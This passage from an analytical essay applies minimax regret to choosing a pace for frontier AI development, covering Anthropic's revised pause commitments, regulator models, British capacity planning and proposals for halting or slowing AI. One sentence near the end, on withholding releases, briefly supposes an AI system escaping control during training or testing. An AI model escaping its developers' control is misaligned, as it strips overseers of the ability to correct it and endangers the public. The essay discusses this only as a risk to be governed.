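In *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (July 2026), Cheaheon Lim and Yechan Park apply the same idea to plans that depend on data. They ask whether somebody who chose a rule by minimax regret before a trial would still want to follow it afterwards. In one of their examples, 550 of 1,000 patients recover on treatment 0 and 99 of 100 recover on treatment 1. Most people would choose treatment 1, but the minimax regret rule selects treatment 0 because it compares how far each treatment's successes exceed half its patients, which is 50 for treatment 0 and 49 for treatment 1.

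That choice would make sense to someone certain that the two recovery rates differ by about 2.3 percentage points. The trial's estimate of the difference is 44 points, with a standard error of about 2. The example is extreme, since the trial is supposed to assign patients by tossing a fair coin, which would practically never split them 1,000 to 100. But Lim and Park also simulate trials with 1,000 observations, and find that the minimax regret rule rejects some treatments that a conventional test would favour. This happens often enough to matter, particularly when recovery rates are close to 0 or 100%.

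Under their alternative, the planner names in advance the set of probabilities she would take seriously after each possible result. For each result, she finds each action's largest expected regret over that set. She then chooses the plan with the lowest average of these regrets, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. She won't want to deviate, because the plan already contains the action she will prefer after each result. If she can pair any action with any result, the weights don't affect the plan, as long as every result has some chance of occurring.

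A government could use this method to decide in advance which safety test results should trigger a pause. It would need a view about how to interpret each result, but it wouldn't need probabilities for Easy and Hard before the tests. But the method deals with new data, whereas the student's trouble began when an option lapsed. A government that waited for one more round of tests could still lose its chance to pause early.

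### Anthropic's revised pause commitment

In February 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed its published plan for pausing under certain conditions. The plan was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the company's safety procedures fell behind.

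Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the change, required stronger safeguards once a model reached certain levels of capability. One set, the ASL-3 Security Standard, protects a model against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers. If Anthropic was training a model at least as capable as one that needed this standard, and had not yet met the standard, the policy committed it to a pause: "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". A footnote added that Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, on the ground that Anthropic would then be adding little to the total risk.

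Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) makes delay depend on competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning roughly those that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Anthropic commits itself to delaying in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
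- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

If a careless competitor is close behind, neither commitment applies. The company can still pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate, and it added a clarification to that effect in April 2026, according to the version history published by Anthropic (2026).

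The new policy attributes the change to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, and if one paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company that paused would also lose the ability to do safety research. Anthropic wrote that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, repeats both points.

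In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) also described what it had learned since 2023. It had hoped that a model crossing a set threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed one. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which undermined the claim that the risk was low but didn't establish that it was high. Governments had moved slowly, and political attention had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. Later models might need safeguards that one company couldn't put in place alone. Anthropic considered defining the higher safety levels to be easy to meet, but decided this would defeat their purpose.

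Like the student, Anthropic planned to stop later and revised the plan before stopping. But nothing in these documents shows that the company reasoned by minimax regret. They don't mention an earlier chance to pause whose loss made a later pause look worse. The new policy requires the company to explain whether its models' benefits justify their risks, which is closer to ordinary cost-benefit reasoning.

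Changed circumstances alone may explain the revision. In the AI example, suppose rivals keep going during next year's pause, so its payoff in Hard falls from 3 to 1. Continuing is then better in both states, 5 against 3 in Easy and 2 against 1 in Hard. Dropping the plan is therefore best under maximin, expected value and minimax regret, even if the forgone early pause stays in the benchmark. Anthropic's argument about careless competitors is of this kind. How much a lone pause would achieve is a factual question, and Anthropic's documents offer more reasoning than evidence about it.

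People also disagree about how firm the old plan was. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, points out in his personal account, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that Anthropic could always revise the policy, although it was easy to get the impression that the policy meant "binding ourselves to the mast". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the revision as abandoning many earlier commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous, and asks how far the company broke its promises.

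The new version somewhat resembles sophisticated planning, since Anthropic dropped a commitment it expected to be unable or unwilling to keep and adopted ones it thought achievable. This makes a later reversal less likely, but it also gives competitors less reason to expect Anthropic to stop. If they would have paused only alongside Anthropic, the revision makes the careless race it was meant to prepare for a little more likely.

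## Choosing a pace on a continuous scale

The earlier tables listed three or four options, but a government that can limit the computing power used to develop AI can set the limit almost anywhere, so its menu is a range of paces. A government using minimax regret would then choose a moderate pace, and which one depends on the slowest and fastest paces available.

### The minimax regret pace

Let x be the pace of frontier AI development, where 0 means stopped and 1 means full speed. Leave Backfire out for now and suppose the payoffs lie on straight lines:

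payoff in Easy = 40 + 60x

payoff in Hard = 80 − 80x

At full speed the payoffs are the same as Race's, 100 if AI is easy and 0 if it is hard. At a standstill they are 40 and 80. These values fit a pause that gives researchers the time they need if AI is hard, but that nobody lifts if it is easy.

The menu runs from a slowest pace m to a fastest pace M. Faster is always better in Easy, so the benchmark there is the payoff at M. Slower is always better in Hard, so the benchmark there is the payoff at m. Subtracting the payoff at x from each benchmark gives

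regret in Easy = 60(M − x)

regret in Hard = 80(x − m)

Going faster reduces the first regret and increases the second. The larger of the two is therefore smallest where they are equal, and solving 60(M − x) = 80(x − m) gives

x = (60M + 80m) / 140

The chosen pace is a weighted average of the two ends of the range. The slow end gets more weight because extra speed does more harm in Hard than good in Easy. The pace depends on both ends, even though the rule never selects either.

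On the range from 0 to 1, the formula gives a pace of 0.43. Because the payoffs are linear in pace, this does as well in each state as a lottery with a 43% chance of full speed and a 57% chance of stopping. A government can adopt a moderate pace directly, so it doesn't need Savage's lotteries, which looked impractical for AI policy. The equivalence assumes that half speed brings half the benefit and half the danger, which may well be false.

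### Three ranges

| Range of paces | Benchmark in Easy | Benchmark in Hard | Minimax regret picks | Its largest regret | Maximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 100 | 80 | 0.43 | 34.3 | 0.29 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 100 | 60 | 0.57 | 25.7 | 0.29 |
| 0 to 1.5 | 130 | 80 | 0.64 | 51.4 | 0.29 |

In the second row, somebody has removed the slowest quarter of the range, perhaps by arguing that no government would go that slowly. The rule's original choice, 0.43, is still available. But the best available payoff in Hard falls from 80 to 60, so every remaining pace has 20 points less regret there, and the two regrets are now equal at a faster pace.

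In the third row, public money would let developers go 1.5 times as fast as they can now. A pace of 1.5 would have a payoff of 130 in Easy and −40 in Hard. The rule doesn't choose any pace above 1, but its choice rises from 0.43 to 0.64, which lowers the payoff in Hard from 46 to about 29. Both changes violate the contraction property, because in each case the rule chooses a pace from the wider range that it doesn't choose from a narrower range that includes it.

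The Crash programme had the same kind of effect on a list of options, but only when its claimed payoff was high enough. On a continuous scale there is no such threshold. Raising the top of the range by 0.01 raises the chosen pace by about 0.004, and raising the bottom by 0.01 raises it by about 0.006. Even a small dispute about which paces are realistic therefore always changes the answer a little, and a series of these changes may go unnoticed.

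Paces in the middle of the range have no such influence, because none of them is best in either state. If the government could choose only multiples of 0.1, for example, it would pick 0.4.

Maximin picks the pace at which the two payoffs are equal, because any other pace lowers one of them. Solving 40 + 60x = 80 − 80x gives x = 0.29 and a payoff of about 57 in either state. Neither m nor M appears in that equation, so maximin gives the same answer for all three ranges. The answer would change only if the range excluded 0.29. If the slowest pace allowed were 0.4, for instance, maximin would pick 0.4.

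Someone who maximises expected payoff picks the fastest pace available if the probability of Hard is below three in seven, and the slowest if it is higher. Adding an even faster pace changes their choice only if they pick the new pace.

In this example, maximin is more cautious than minimax regret, the other rule that doesn't use probabilities. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a survey of models that combine the economy and the climate, also describes minimax regret as less conservative than maximin. It cites Iverson's 2012 application of minimax regret to climate policy, where the unknowns include how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases and how much damage follows.

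### When the ends of the range stop mattering

Narrowing the range of paces, like adding an option to a list, can change the answer only if it moves a benchmark. Zachary (2016), in *Least worst regret analysis for decision making under uncertainty*, calls this dependence on unchosen options a "dubious property" of the rule.

With straight-line payoffs, the best pace is always at one end of the range, so moving either end affects the rule's choice. But suppose that going faster than 1 adds no benefit even in Easy, because hurried developers make serious mistakes. The Easy benchmark then stays at 100 when the range extends to 1.5, and the rule still picks 0.43.

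The slow end of the scale can stop mattering in the same way. In Bostrom's model, if the initial risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, so adding a century-long pause to the menu would not raise the benchmark. If more speed or more delay eventually stops helping, the exact limit may not matter, so it is worth checking this before arguing about which extreme paces belong on the menu.

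### Two scenarios settle one quantity

The rule's sensitivity to the list of scenarios takes a precise form on a continuous scale. Anderson and Zachary prove in their Lemma 3 that a planner who chooses one quantity, such as a pace, could discard all but two of the scenarios and still get the same answer. With n quantities to choose, at most n + 1 scenarios are needed. The lemma has three conditions:

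- The set of allowed choices is convex, meaning that anything between two allowed choices is also allowed.
- The regret in each scenario is quasiconvex. For a single quantity, this means that once regret starts to rise as the quantity increases, it never falls again.
- Whichever scenarios the planner includes, exactly one choice makes the largest regret as small as possible.

The reason is simple when the planner chooses a single quantity and the answer is not at either end of the range. Among the scenarios with the largest regret at the chosen pace, there must be at least one where going faster would not reduce regret and at least one where going slower would not. Otherwise a different pace would have a smaller maximum regret. The planner could delete every scenario except these two and the chosen pace would stay the same. The lemma also covers rules that use costs instead of regrets, including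 maximin.

Restoring Backfire to the example shows this. Assume that its payoff rises linearly from 0 at a pace of 0 (the pause) to 90 at a pace of 1 (Race). The regret in Backfire at pace x is then 90(1 − x), which is larger than the regret in Easy at every pace below 1. The answer now depends on Backfire and Hard, and the pace that minimizes maximum regret is 90/170, or about 0.53. The payoff of full speed in Easy could rise from 100 to 130 without changing that pace. Two forecasters who disagreed only about the benefits of safe AI, within those limits, would therefore choose the same pace under this rule.

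If a commission on AI pace considered a dozen scenarios under these conditions, ten of them could have no effect on its recommendation. Adding further moderate scenarios would make the analysis look balanced but might not change the recommendation.

The lemma doesn't apply to yes-or-no choices, because nothing lies between doing a project and not doing it. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios. The minimax regret choice is to do none of the projects, but deleting any one scenario changes it to doing at least one project. All five scenarios therefore affect the choice, although the formula would have given a limit of four.

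### British electricity planning

National Grid, which ran Britain's electricity system, used minimax regret to advise the government on how much generating capacity to secure. Planners there call the rule "least worst regret". In its 2015 report, which covered the winter of 2019–20, the company weighed the cost of shortages against the cost of excess capacity. It valued each megawatt-hour of unmet demand at £17,000 and put the cost of capacity at £49,000 per megawatt per year.

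The report considered five major scenarios and 14 variations on them. Zachary found that two of the variations determined the result. Slow Progression Low Demand was at the low end of the need for capacity, and Consumer Power Cold was at the high end. Their regret curves cross at 47.8 gigawatts (GW), the same figure that minimax regret gives for all 19 scenarios together.

National Grid recommended 47.9 GW. It chose from only 19 levels of capacity, each just enough to meet the official reliability standard in one scenario, whereas Zachary allowed any level. He considers the difference negligible compared with the other uncertainties. But under National Grid's method, adding a scenario also adds an option to the menu.

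Extending the range of capacities would not have changed Zachary's answer. Beyond some point, more capacity costs more than the shortages it prevents, so each scenario has a best level, which remains the benchmark however far the range extends. This makes electricity planning easier than choosing an AI pace, where some people think more speed would always help if AI were safe.

In this case, using probabilities would have led to nearly the same recommendation. Treating all 19 scenarios as equally likely gives 48.0 GW, and treating the five major ones as equally likely gives 47.7 GW. Zachary explains that the results are close because the regret curves had nearly the same shape and the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced between the extremes. A planner who considered only the two decisive scenarios would get 47.8 GW by assigning a probability of 68% to the low-demand one and 32% to the cold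 one.

The government's Panel of Technical Experts, in its *Final Report on National Grid's Electricity Capacity Report* (2015), accepted least worst regret as a conservative approach to risk but had reservations about how National Grid treated extreme weather. People can estimate how often very cold winters occur, yet the company treated them like scenarios whose probabilities nobody knows. In a sensitivity test, weighting the scenarios made no material difference that year. The objection is still sound in principle, since one of the two decisive scenarios was apparently a cold winter.

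The panel also pointed out that National Grid would suffer some loss of reputation from a blackout but would pay none of the cost of buying too much capacity. The panel found no evidence that the company had exploited its position, but whoever chooses the extreme scenarios has a lot of influence over the result. Anderson and Zachary report that the panel was still concerned in 2021 about how extreme the two decisive scenarios were.

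### Projects considered together or separately

National Grid also used the rule to decide each year which improvements to the electricity network to start. Anderson and Zachary's warning about firms gaming project selection applies to decisions of this kind.

They also show that the answer can depend on whether the planner considers projects separately or together. Suppose there are two identical projects, and each affects costs as follows:

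| | Scenario A | Scenario B |
|---|---|---|
| Reject the project | 0 | 4 |
| Approve the project | 3 | 0 |

Considered alone, each project has a largest regret of 3 if approved and 4 if rejected, so the planner approves both. If the planner instead considers the projects together and adds up their costs, approving both costs 6 in A, rejecting both costs 8 in B, and approving one costs 3 in A and 4 in B. These costs are also the regrets, because the best available cost is 0 in both scenarios. The planner now approves only one project, which limits the largest regret to 4.

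The same could happen with limits on two kinds of AI research. A regulator might adopt both limits if it reviewed them separately but only one if it reviewed them together, even if their effects simply add up.

### A speed limit for a firm that may know more

Two economic models from 2026 treat the pace of technology in much more detail than the straight lines above. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm, such as an AI developer, that decides at each date how far to scale up a technology and cannot reverse the decision. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and people find out both by scaling it up, which is risky, and by waiting, which delays the benefits.

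The regulator sets charges that depend on how far and how fast the firm has gone. These can include strict limits, since an infinite charge amounts to a ban. The regulator knows only that the firm will learn at least as much as the regulator does, not what the firm will learn. It may also know nothing about the firm's preferences except that the firm is at least as willing to take risks as society, perhaps because the firm would keep a large share of the gains or bear little of the harm.

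Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an *adaptive speed limit* gives the best guarantee. The regulator works out how far it would scale the technology at each date if it were in charge and had only its own information. It uses that path as a cap, updates the cap as evidence arrives, and charges the firm nothing for staying at or below it. A firm that stops short of the cap doesn't weaken the guarantee. The firm is at least as willing to take risks as society, so its caution suggests that it has learned something society would also want to act on. The argument doesn't cover firms that are more cautious than society.

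If the technology has only a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is also the only such rule that is time-consistent. A regulator following a time-consistent rule never reaches a point where a different rule would do at least as well against every possible firm and better against some. The regulator would therefore not switch rules for this reason, even if it had not committed itself in advance.

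The model maximises the lowest expected payoff across the possible firms, which is a form of maximin and does not involve regret. It also uses probabilities, because the regulator and the firm start with a shared estimate of how likely the technology is to be beneficial.

The set of possible technology levels is fixed in the model. Adding a higher level would not change the speed limit unless the regulator would choose that level in some circumstances. Under minimax regret, adding one probably could change the limit even without that condition. If the firm already knew whether the technology was beneficial, the regulator's best policy would be to let it go as far as it liked. A higher maximum level would raise the expected payoff of that policy, and so raise the regret from any existing limit. The regulator might then choose a looser limit, possibly one that still didn't allow the new level.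 Adding a lower level could not have a similar effect, because the model always allows the technology to stay at zero.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline for development

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator that makes two promises about AI. One is a ceiling on the risk of catastrophe in any month. The other is a deadline for each level of capability, which must arrive no more than a set number of months later than it would at full speed, so that a rival doesn't overtake. Before it knows how productive safety research is, the regulator must commit to a rule for dividing a developer's computing power between customers, capabilities research and safety research.

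Gan's numerical scenario takes its main judgments from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly all intellectual tasks, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. The deadline allows 12 months of delay, so development can take at most 30 months.

Without any safety research, the final system's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so researchers must halve it nearly six times. At the productivity Gan fits to the group's judgments, each halving takes 2.9 months even with all computing power devoted to safety, so the work takes 17.2 months in total. If productivity is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, no rule can keep both promises.

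Gan also gives a rule that works whenever productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. The developer spends the first year entirely on safety research, then follows the full-speed path a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so following the path takes an eighth of the computing power instead of half, leaving the rest for safety research. At a productivity of 0.69, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of the services they would have had over five years. Gan leaves open whether any rule can keep both promises when productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69.

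These figures follow from one group's judgments, and nobody has measured how much risk a month of safety research removes. If it removes none, slowing down can increase the risk, because a dangerous system is in use for longer at each stage. In that case, limiting the share of computing power used for capability research raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in Gan's scenario. The straight line for Hard excludes this possibility because slower is always safer on it.

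Gan's main analysis doesn't use regret. A rule passes if it keeps both promises at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, so adding another rule to the menu can't make a passing rule fail. Using minimax regret would first require putting lost services and the chance of catastrophe on a single payoff scale, but Gan reports them separately and never says how to weigh one against the other.

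If someone supplied that scale, the deadline would also determine the slowest development allowed. A longer deadline would allow slower plans, which might be the best ones if safety research is weak but not useless. They would then raise the benchmark for that case, which could lead the regulator to choose a slower plan than before, even if it wasn't one of the newly allowed ones.

The straight-line example gives a rough idea of the effect. If x is the average pace, finishing an 18-month programme within 30 months requires x to be at least 18/30, or 0.6. Between 0.6 and 1, minimax regret selects 0.77. Suppose a new estimate of the rival's progress cuts the permitted delay from 12 months to six but leaves the payoffs unchanged. The slowest allowed pace rises to 0.75, and minimax regret now selects 0.86, even though 0.77 would still meet the deadline. Maximin's choice also rises, from 0.6 to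 0.75, but only because 0.6 is no longer allowed.

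## Which options each decision maker has

A tighter deadline removes the slowest paces from a regulator's menu. The menu depends even more on who is deciding, because a laboratory, a national government and a group of governments can do quite different things about AI. Regret is meant to measure what the decision maker lost by not choosing differently, so the benchmark should include only options the decision maker could have taken.

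### One table, three choosers

Suppose that a laboratory can only race or quit for good, and that quitting has the same payoffs as the permanent ban. A coalition of governments can also enforce a conditional pause, and a better equipped coalition can slow dangerous work selectively as well.

| Chooser | Race | Permanent ban | Conditional pause | Differential slowdown | Minimax regret picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
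| Laboratory | 40 | 60 | – | – | Race |
| Coalition that can enforce a pause | 80 | 60 | 90 | – | Permanent ban |
| Coalition that can also slow selectively | 80 | 60 | 90 | 30 | Differential slowdown |

The numbers are largest regrets and match those given earlier for these menus. The first coalition has more power than the laboratory, but under the same rule it chooses an option that the laboratory also had and rejected.

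If a laboratory used the coalition's benchmark, its largest regret would be 80 for racing and 60 for quitting, so it would wrongly quit because of a pause it had no power to bring about. Halpern and Leung's case for keeping forgone options in the benchmark doesn't justify including the pause, since it concerns options the chooser once had.

The first row also overstates the laboratory's influence. If its rivals carried on at the same speed, the world would get about 100, 0 and 90 whether or not the laboratory quit. Both options would then have almost no regret, and the verdict would depend on small effects, such as whether the benefit of the laboratory's safety research outweighs the harm from its part in the competition. Changing the decision maker can therefore change an option's payoffs as well as the list of options.

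People who agree about the future may still have good reason to act differently. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that the head of a frontier laboratory and a research funder could accept the same forecasts but face different limits on how quickly they can act.

### The menus in recent proposals

Public proposals about slowing AI differ considerably in whom they expect to act. The shortest, the Statement on Superintelligence, calls for a prohibition on AI far beyond human ability. The Future of Life Institute gives its full wording. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) report in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that tens of thousands of people signed the statement in late 2025. They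 have drafted a treaty that would put such a prohibition into practice.

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). President Trump rejected the idea, according to the newsletter post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) makes the academic case against racing.

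| Source | Who chooses | Option favoured | Left out or rejected | When a halt would end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Nobody named | Prohibition | Slower development | Not before scientists agree that it is safe and the public supports it |
| Scher and colleagues | Coalition led by the US and China | Halt to large training runs and some research | Licensing, a joint project, racing ahead | When conditions are met, potentially after decades |
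| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | US government, working with others | Tools to control the pace | A stop or pause | No halt proposed |
| Amodei | Companies, then democracies, then other states too | Slower gains in capability | An outright halt | No halt proposed |
| Trump | US government | Winning the race | A slowdown | No halt proposed |
| Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum | Mainly states | Not racing, with cooperation | Any particular pace | No date given |

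The Statement's signatories want the prohibition "not lifted before" two conditions hold. Meeting the conditions would therefore permit lifting the prohibition but not require it. The public could also refuse consent after the scientists had agreed. In the terms of the running example, this is a conditional pause that could easily get stuck. Since the Statement names no decision maker, it also leaves open whether anybody has this option.

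Scher and colleagues propose an agreement governed by an executive council. The United States and China would be the council's first members, and the coalition would grow from there. The agreement would ban training any model with more than 10²⁴ operations, which is less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, an existing Chinese model. Training runs above 10²² operations would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, outside a monitored facility.

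The halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting it, including a years-long record of success in alignment research (which tries to make AI systems act as people intend), agreement among experts on which methods work, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to continue development. They accept that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case the problem proves hard. World leaders could still end it early.

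A country acting alone has far fewer options. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Even a pause by both countries would probably gain only a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere. If a government could only race or pause alone, minimax regret would favour the pause whenever those six months did more good in Hard than harm in any of the other states. That harm would have to include whatever the country lost by giving up its lead.

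### Proposals that add an option

The "Pacing the Frontier" letter is unusual because its signatories want to enlarge the menu and leave the choice for later. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that they don't ask for a stop or a pause. In the passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they warn that society "may need the option to buy time", that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to control the pace of the whole frontier.

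A government that follows minimax regret would respond to the new tools as the two coalitions did, so it would matter a lot whether the tools first made a conditional pause or a differential slowdown possible. The request may therefore not be one that anyone could accept, even though nobody has to use a new tool.

A halt may well be easier to enforce than a selective slowdown. Scher and colleagues think their agreement would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. The employees complain that the tools don't yet exist, but they want tools to control the pace of development, which is more delicate than stopping it. Frontier training needs thousands of expensive chips, so inspectors with access to data centres can look for forbidden runs. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips will later permit more safe uses with fewer inspections. With the example's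 payoffs, a coalition might therefore choose the ban first and move to the slowdown only when inspection technology improved.

The option to halt could also disappear. Researchers keep finding ways to train AI with less computing power, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the amount needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, it would have fallen 81-fold, and the coalition would have to lower its limit from 10²⁴ operations to about 1.2 × 10²² to hold capability constant, close to the level at which it had planned to stop checking. That is why the agreement also restricts research. During any delay, chips would also spread and governments might build secret facilities. Scher and colleagues use these points, and the difficulty of predicting when a model will become dangerous, to argue against delaying a pause.

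### Who can slow down, and who won't

The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes Amodei's three-step plan, in which each step has a different decision maker. A company can take the first step by itself, by giving outside evaluators the same continuing access as employees so they can check its safety practices. In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, though some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. The third step requires democratic governments to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

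Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that developers use the time well, but he doesn't propose to halt training. He also insists that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies, and he supports restrictions on the chips China can buy. His plan most resembles the differential slowdown, except that the length of his slowdown depends on the size of the American lead.

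Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, suggested another option. He thought that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is more realistic than a joint pause because a laboratory can do it alone. It would help against misuse by customers, but not against a system that escapes control during training or testing.

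Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He rejects the idea that building AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, because he thinks the danger depends heavily on how developers go about it. The follow-up keeps the distinction between what a company can do and what needs a government by listing principles for legislation separately from voluntary actions that Anthropic has taken.

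In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Amodei has to believe competent operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz thinks even the best practices Anthropic hopes to spread are badly inadequate. In effect, they disagree about whether a laboratory has a "build carefully" option that does much better than Race in a Hard world. If that option exists, a menu of only racing and quitting leaves out the most important row; otherwise, adding the row would change little.

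The American government can do more than it has chosen to do. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials' concerns forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers. Those measures limited who could use finished models, so they are only weak evidence that the government could control the training of new ones. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic rules for controlling training. It defines pacing as moderating when AI above a specified capability level is developed, either in one jurisdiction or internationally.

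Although Trump refused a slowdown, it remained on his own government's menu. A government that could slow development but won't has made a choice, and regret should measure how much worse that choice might turn out than the alternatives. If unwillingness removed an option, any government could justify racing by first refusing to consider a pause or a slowdown. In the running example, that would leave Race and the ban, and Race would be the minimax regret choice. A sophisticated planner drops plans that she expects to abandon later, but she has no such reason to ignore something she could do today.

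The refusal constrains everyone else, because neither a laboratory nor another government can make the president sign a treaty. The newsletter post reports a hostile reaction from China as well, where the *Global Times* called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. So no single party could choose a joint American and Chinese pause in September 2026.

### An option that needs a rival's consent

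A government that wants a joint pause can only propose one. Proposing a pause is an option because the government can do it regardless of what anyone else thinks. The rival's willingness to agree is part of the state of the world, because the government neither controls nor knows it.

To see how this affects the verdict, suppose a government can race, offer a permanent ban or offer a conditional pause, and it races if the rival refuses. Each of the three original states then divides into two.

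| Option | Agrees, Easy | Agrees, Hard | Agrees, Backfire | Refuses, Easy | Refuses, Hard | Refuses, Backfire | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 0 | 90 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 80 |
| Offer a ban | 40 | 40 | 40 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Offer a pause | 90 | 80 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

If the rival would refuse, all three options lead to the same race and have no regret. The choice therefore depends only on the states in which the rival would agree, and the rule picks the offer of a ban, just as it picked the ban when a pause was an ordinary option. As with a pause that might stick, the probability of agreement makes no difference unless the government is certain the rival would refuse, in which case all three options tie.

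Moving the rival's decision from the menu to the states doesn't end the dispute over feasibility. People who argued about whether to list the pause as an option would instead argue about whether to list the rival's agreement as a possible state.

Ignoring the odds does little harm when a refused offer leaves the government no worse off. Stopping first and hoping that the rival will follow is riskier. Suppose, leaving out Backfire, that stopping first yields 90 in Easy and 80 in Hard if the rival follows. If the rival doesn't follow, it yields 0 in Hard and y in Easy, where the rival builds safe AI first. If Race is the only alternative, stopping first has the lower maximum regret when y is more than 20. Under this rule, a government should therefore race if it regards a rival's victory as nearly worthless even when AI is safe, and stop first if it doesn't much mind who wins.

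In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) examine when a firm would stop if its rival did. In their economic model, two firms advance their technology until each decides to stop for good. Continuing risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits forever, and this risk stays the same or rises as the leading firm advances. When the risk is low compared with the profits from advancing, each firm prefers to continue whatever the other does. When it is high, each prefers to stop if the other stops and to continue otherwise.

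The second case fits what the heads of two laboratories said in January 2026, as quoted by Fudenberg and Koh. When an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would join, he answered, "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Axios describes the laboratories' position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. If that were right, a laboratory would break a joint pause as soon as it could do so without consequences. But the laboratories mainly need assurance that the others have stopped, if Hassabis and Amodei meant what they said.

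Fast and reliable information can make it safe for a firm to stop. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees at once when the other stops, neither goes past a certain threshold. At that point, the risk of advancing outweighs the profit even for a firm that believes its rival is about to stop. A firm can safely stop there because it knows that the other will see this and have no reason to go on. If the news travels too slowly, both firms may race until disaster, since neither can expect the other to respond promptly if it stops.

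The outcome also depends on how much the firms trust each other. In a version where both firms would prefer to stop at once if the other did, each suspects that its rival may be the kind of firm that never stops. When that suspicion is strong enough, racing to disaster is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither firm would want to change alone. With moderate trust, there is also an equilibrium in which both firms stop immediately. Somewhat faster detection can then make matters worse, because each firm is tempted to wait for proof that the other has stopped. Even faster detection removes that temptation.

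These results depend on a simple model, but they show a difficulty with treating consent as a state. If the rival responds to what the chooser does, "the rival stops" can't be a state, though "the rival would stop if it saw us stop" can be, just as Backfire stands for what would happen if there were a pause. But inspections and a record of keeping promises could change even that disposition. An option that makes a rival more willing to stop would then have a benefit that a table with fixed columns leaves out.

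A government can also act alone and try to stop a rival without its consent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proposal by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues under which states would deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening to sabotage or attack the projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't know whether this is advisable, since a mistaken strike on a data centre could lead to nuclear war. They also expect it to work only for a while, because better algorithms would eventually make large, conspicuous data centres unnecessary.

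### The payoffs in *Against racing to AGI*

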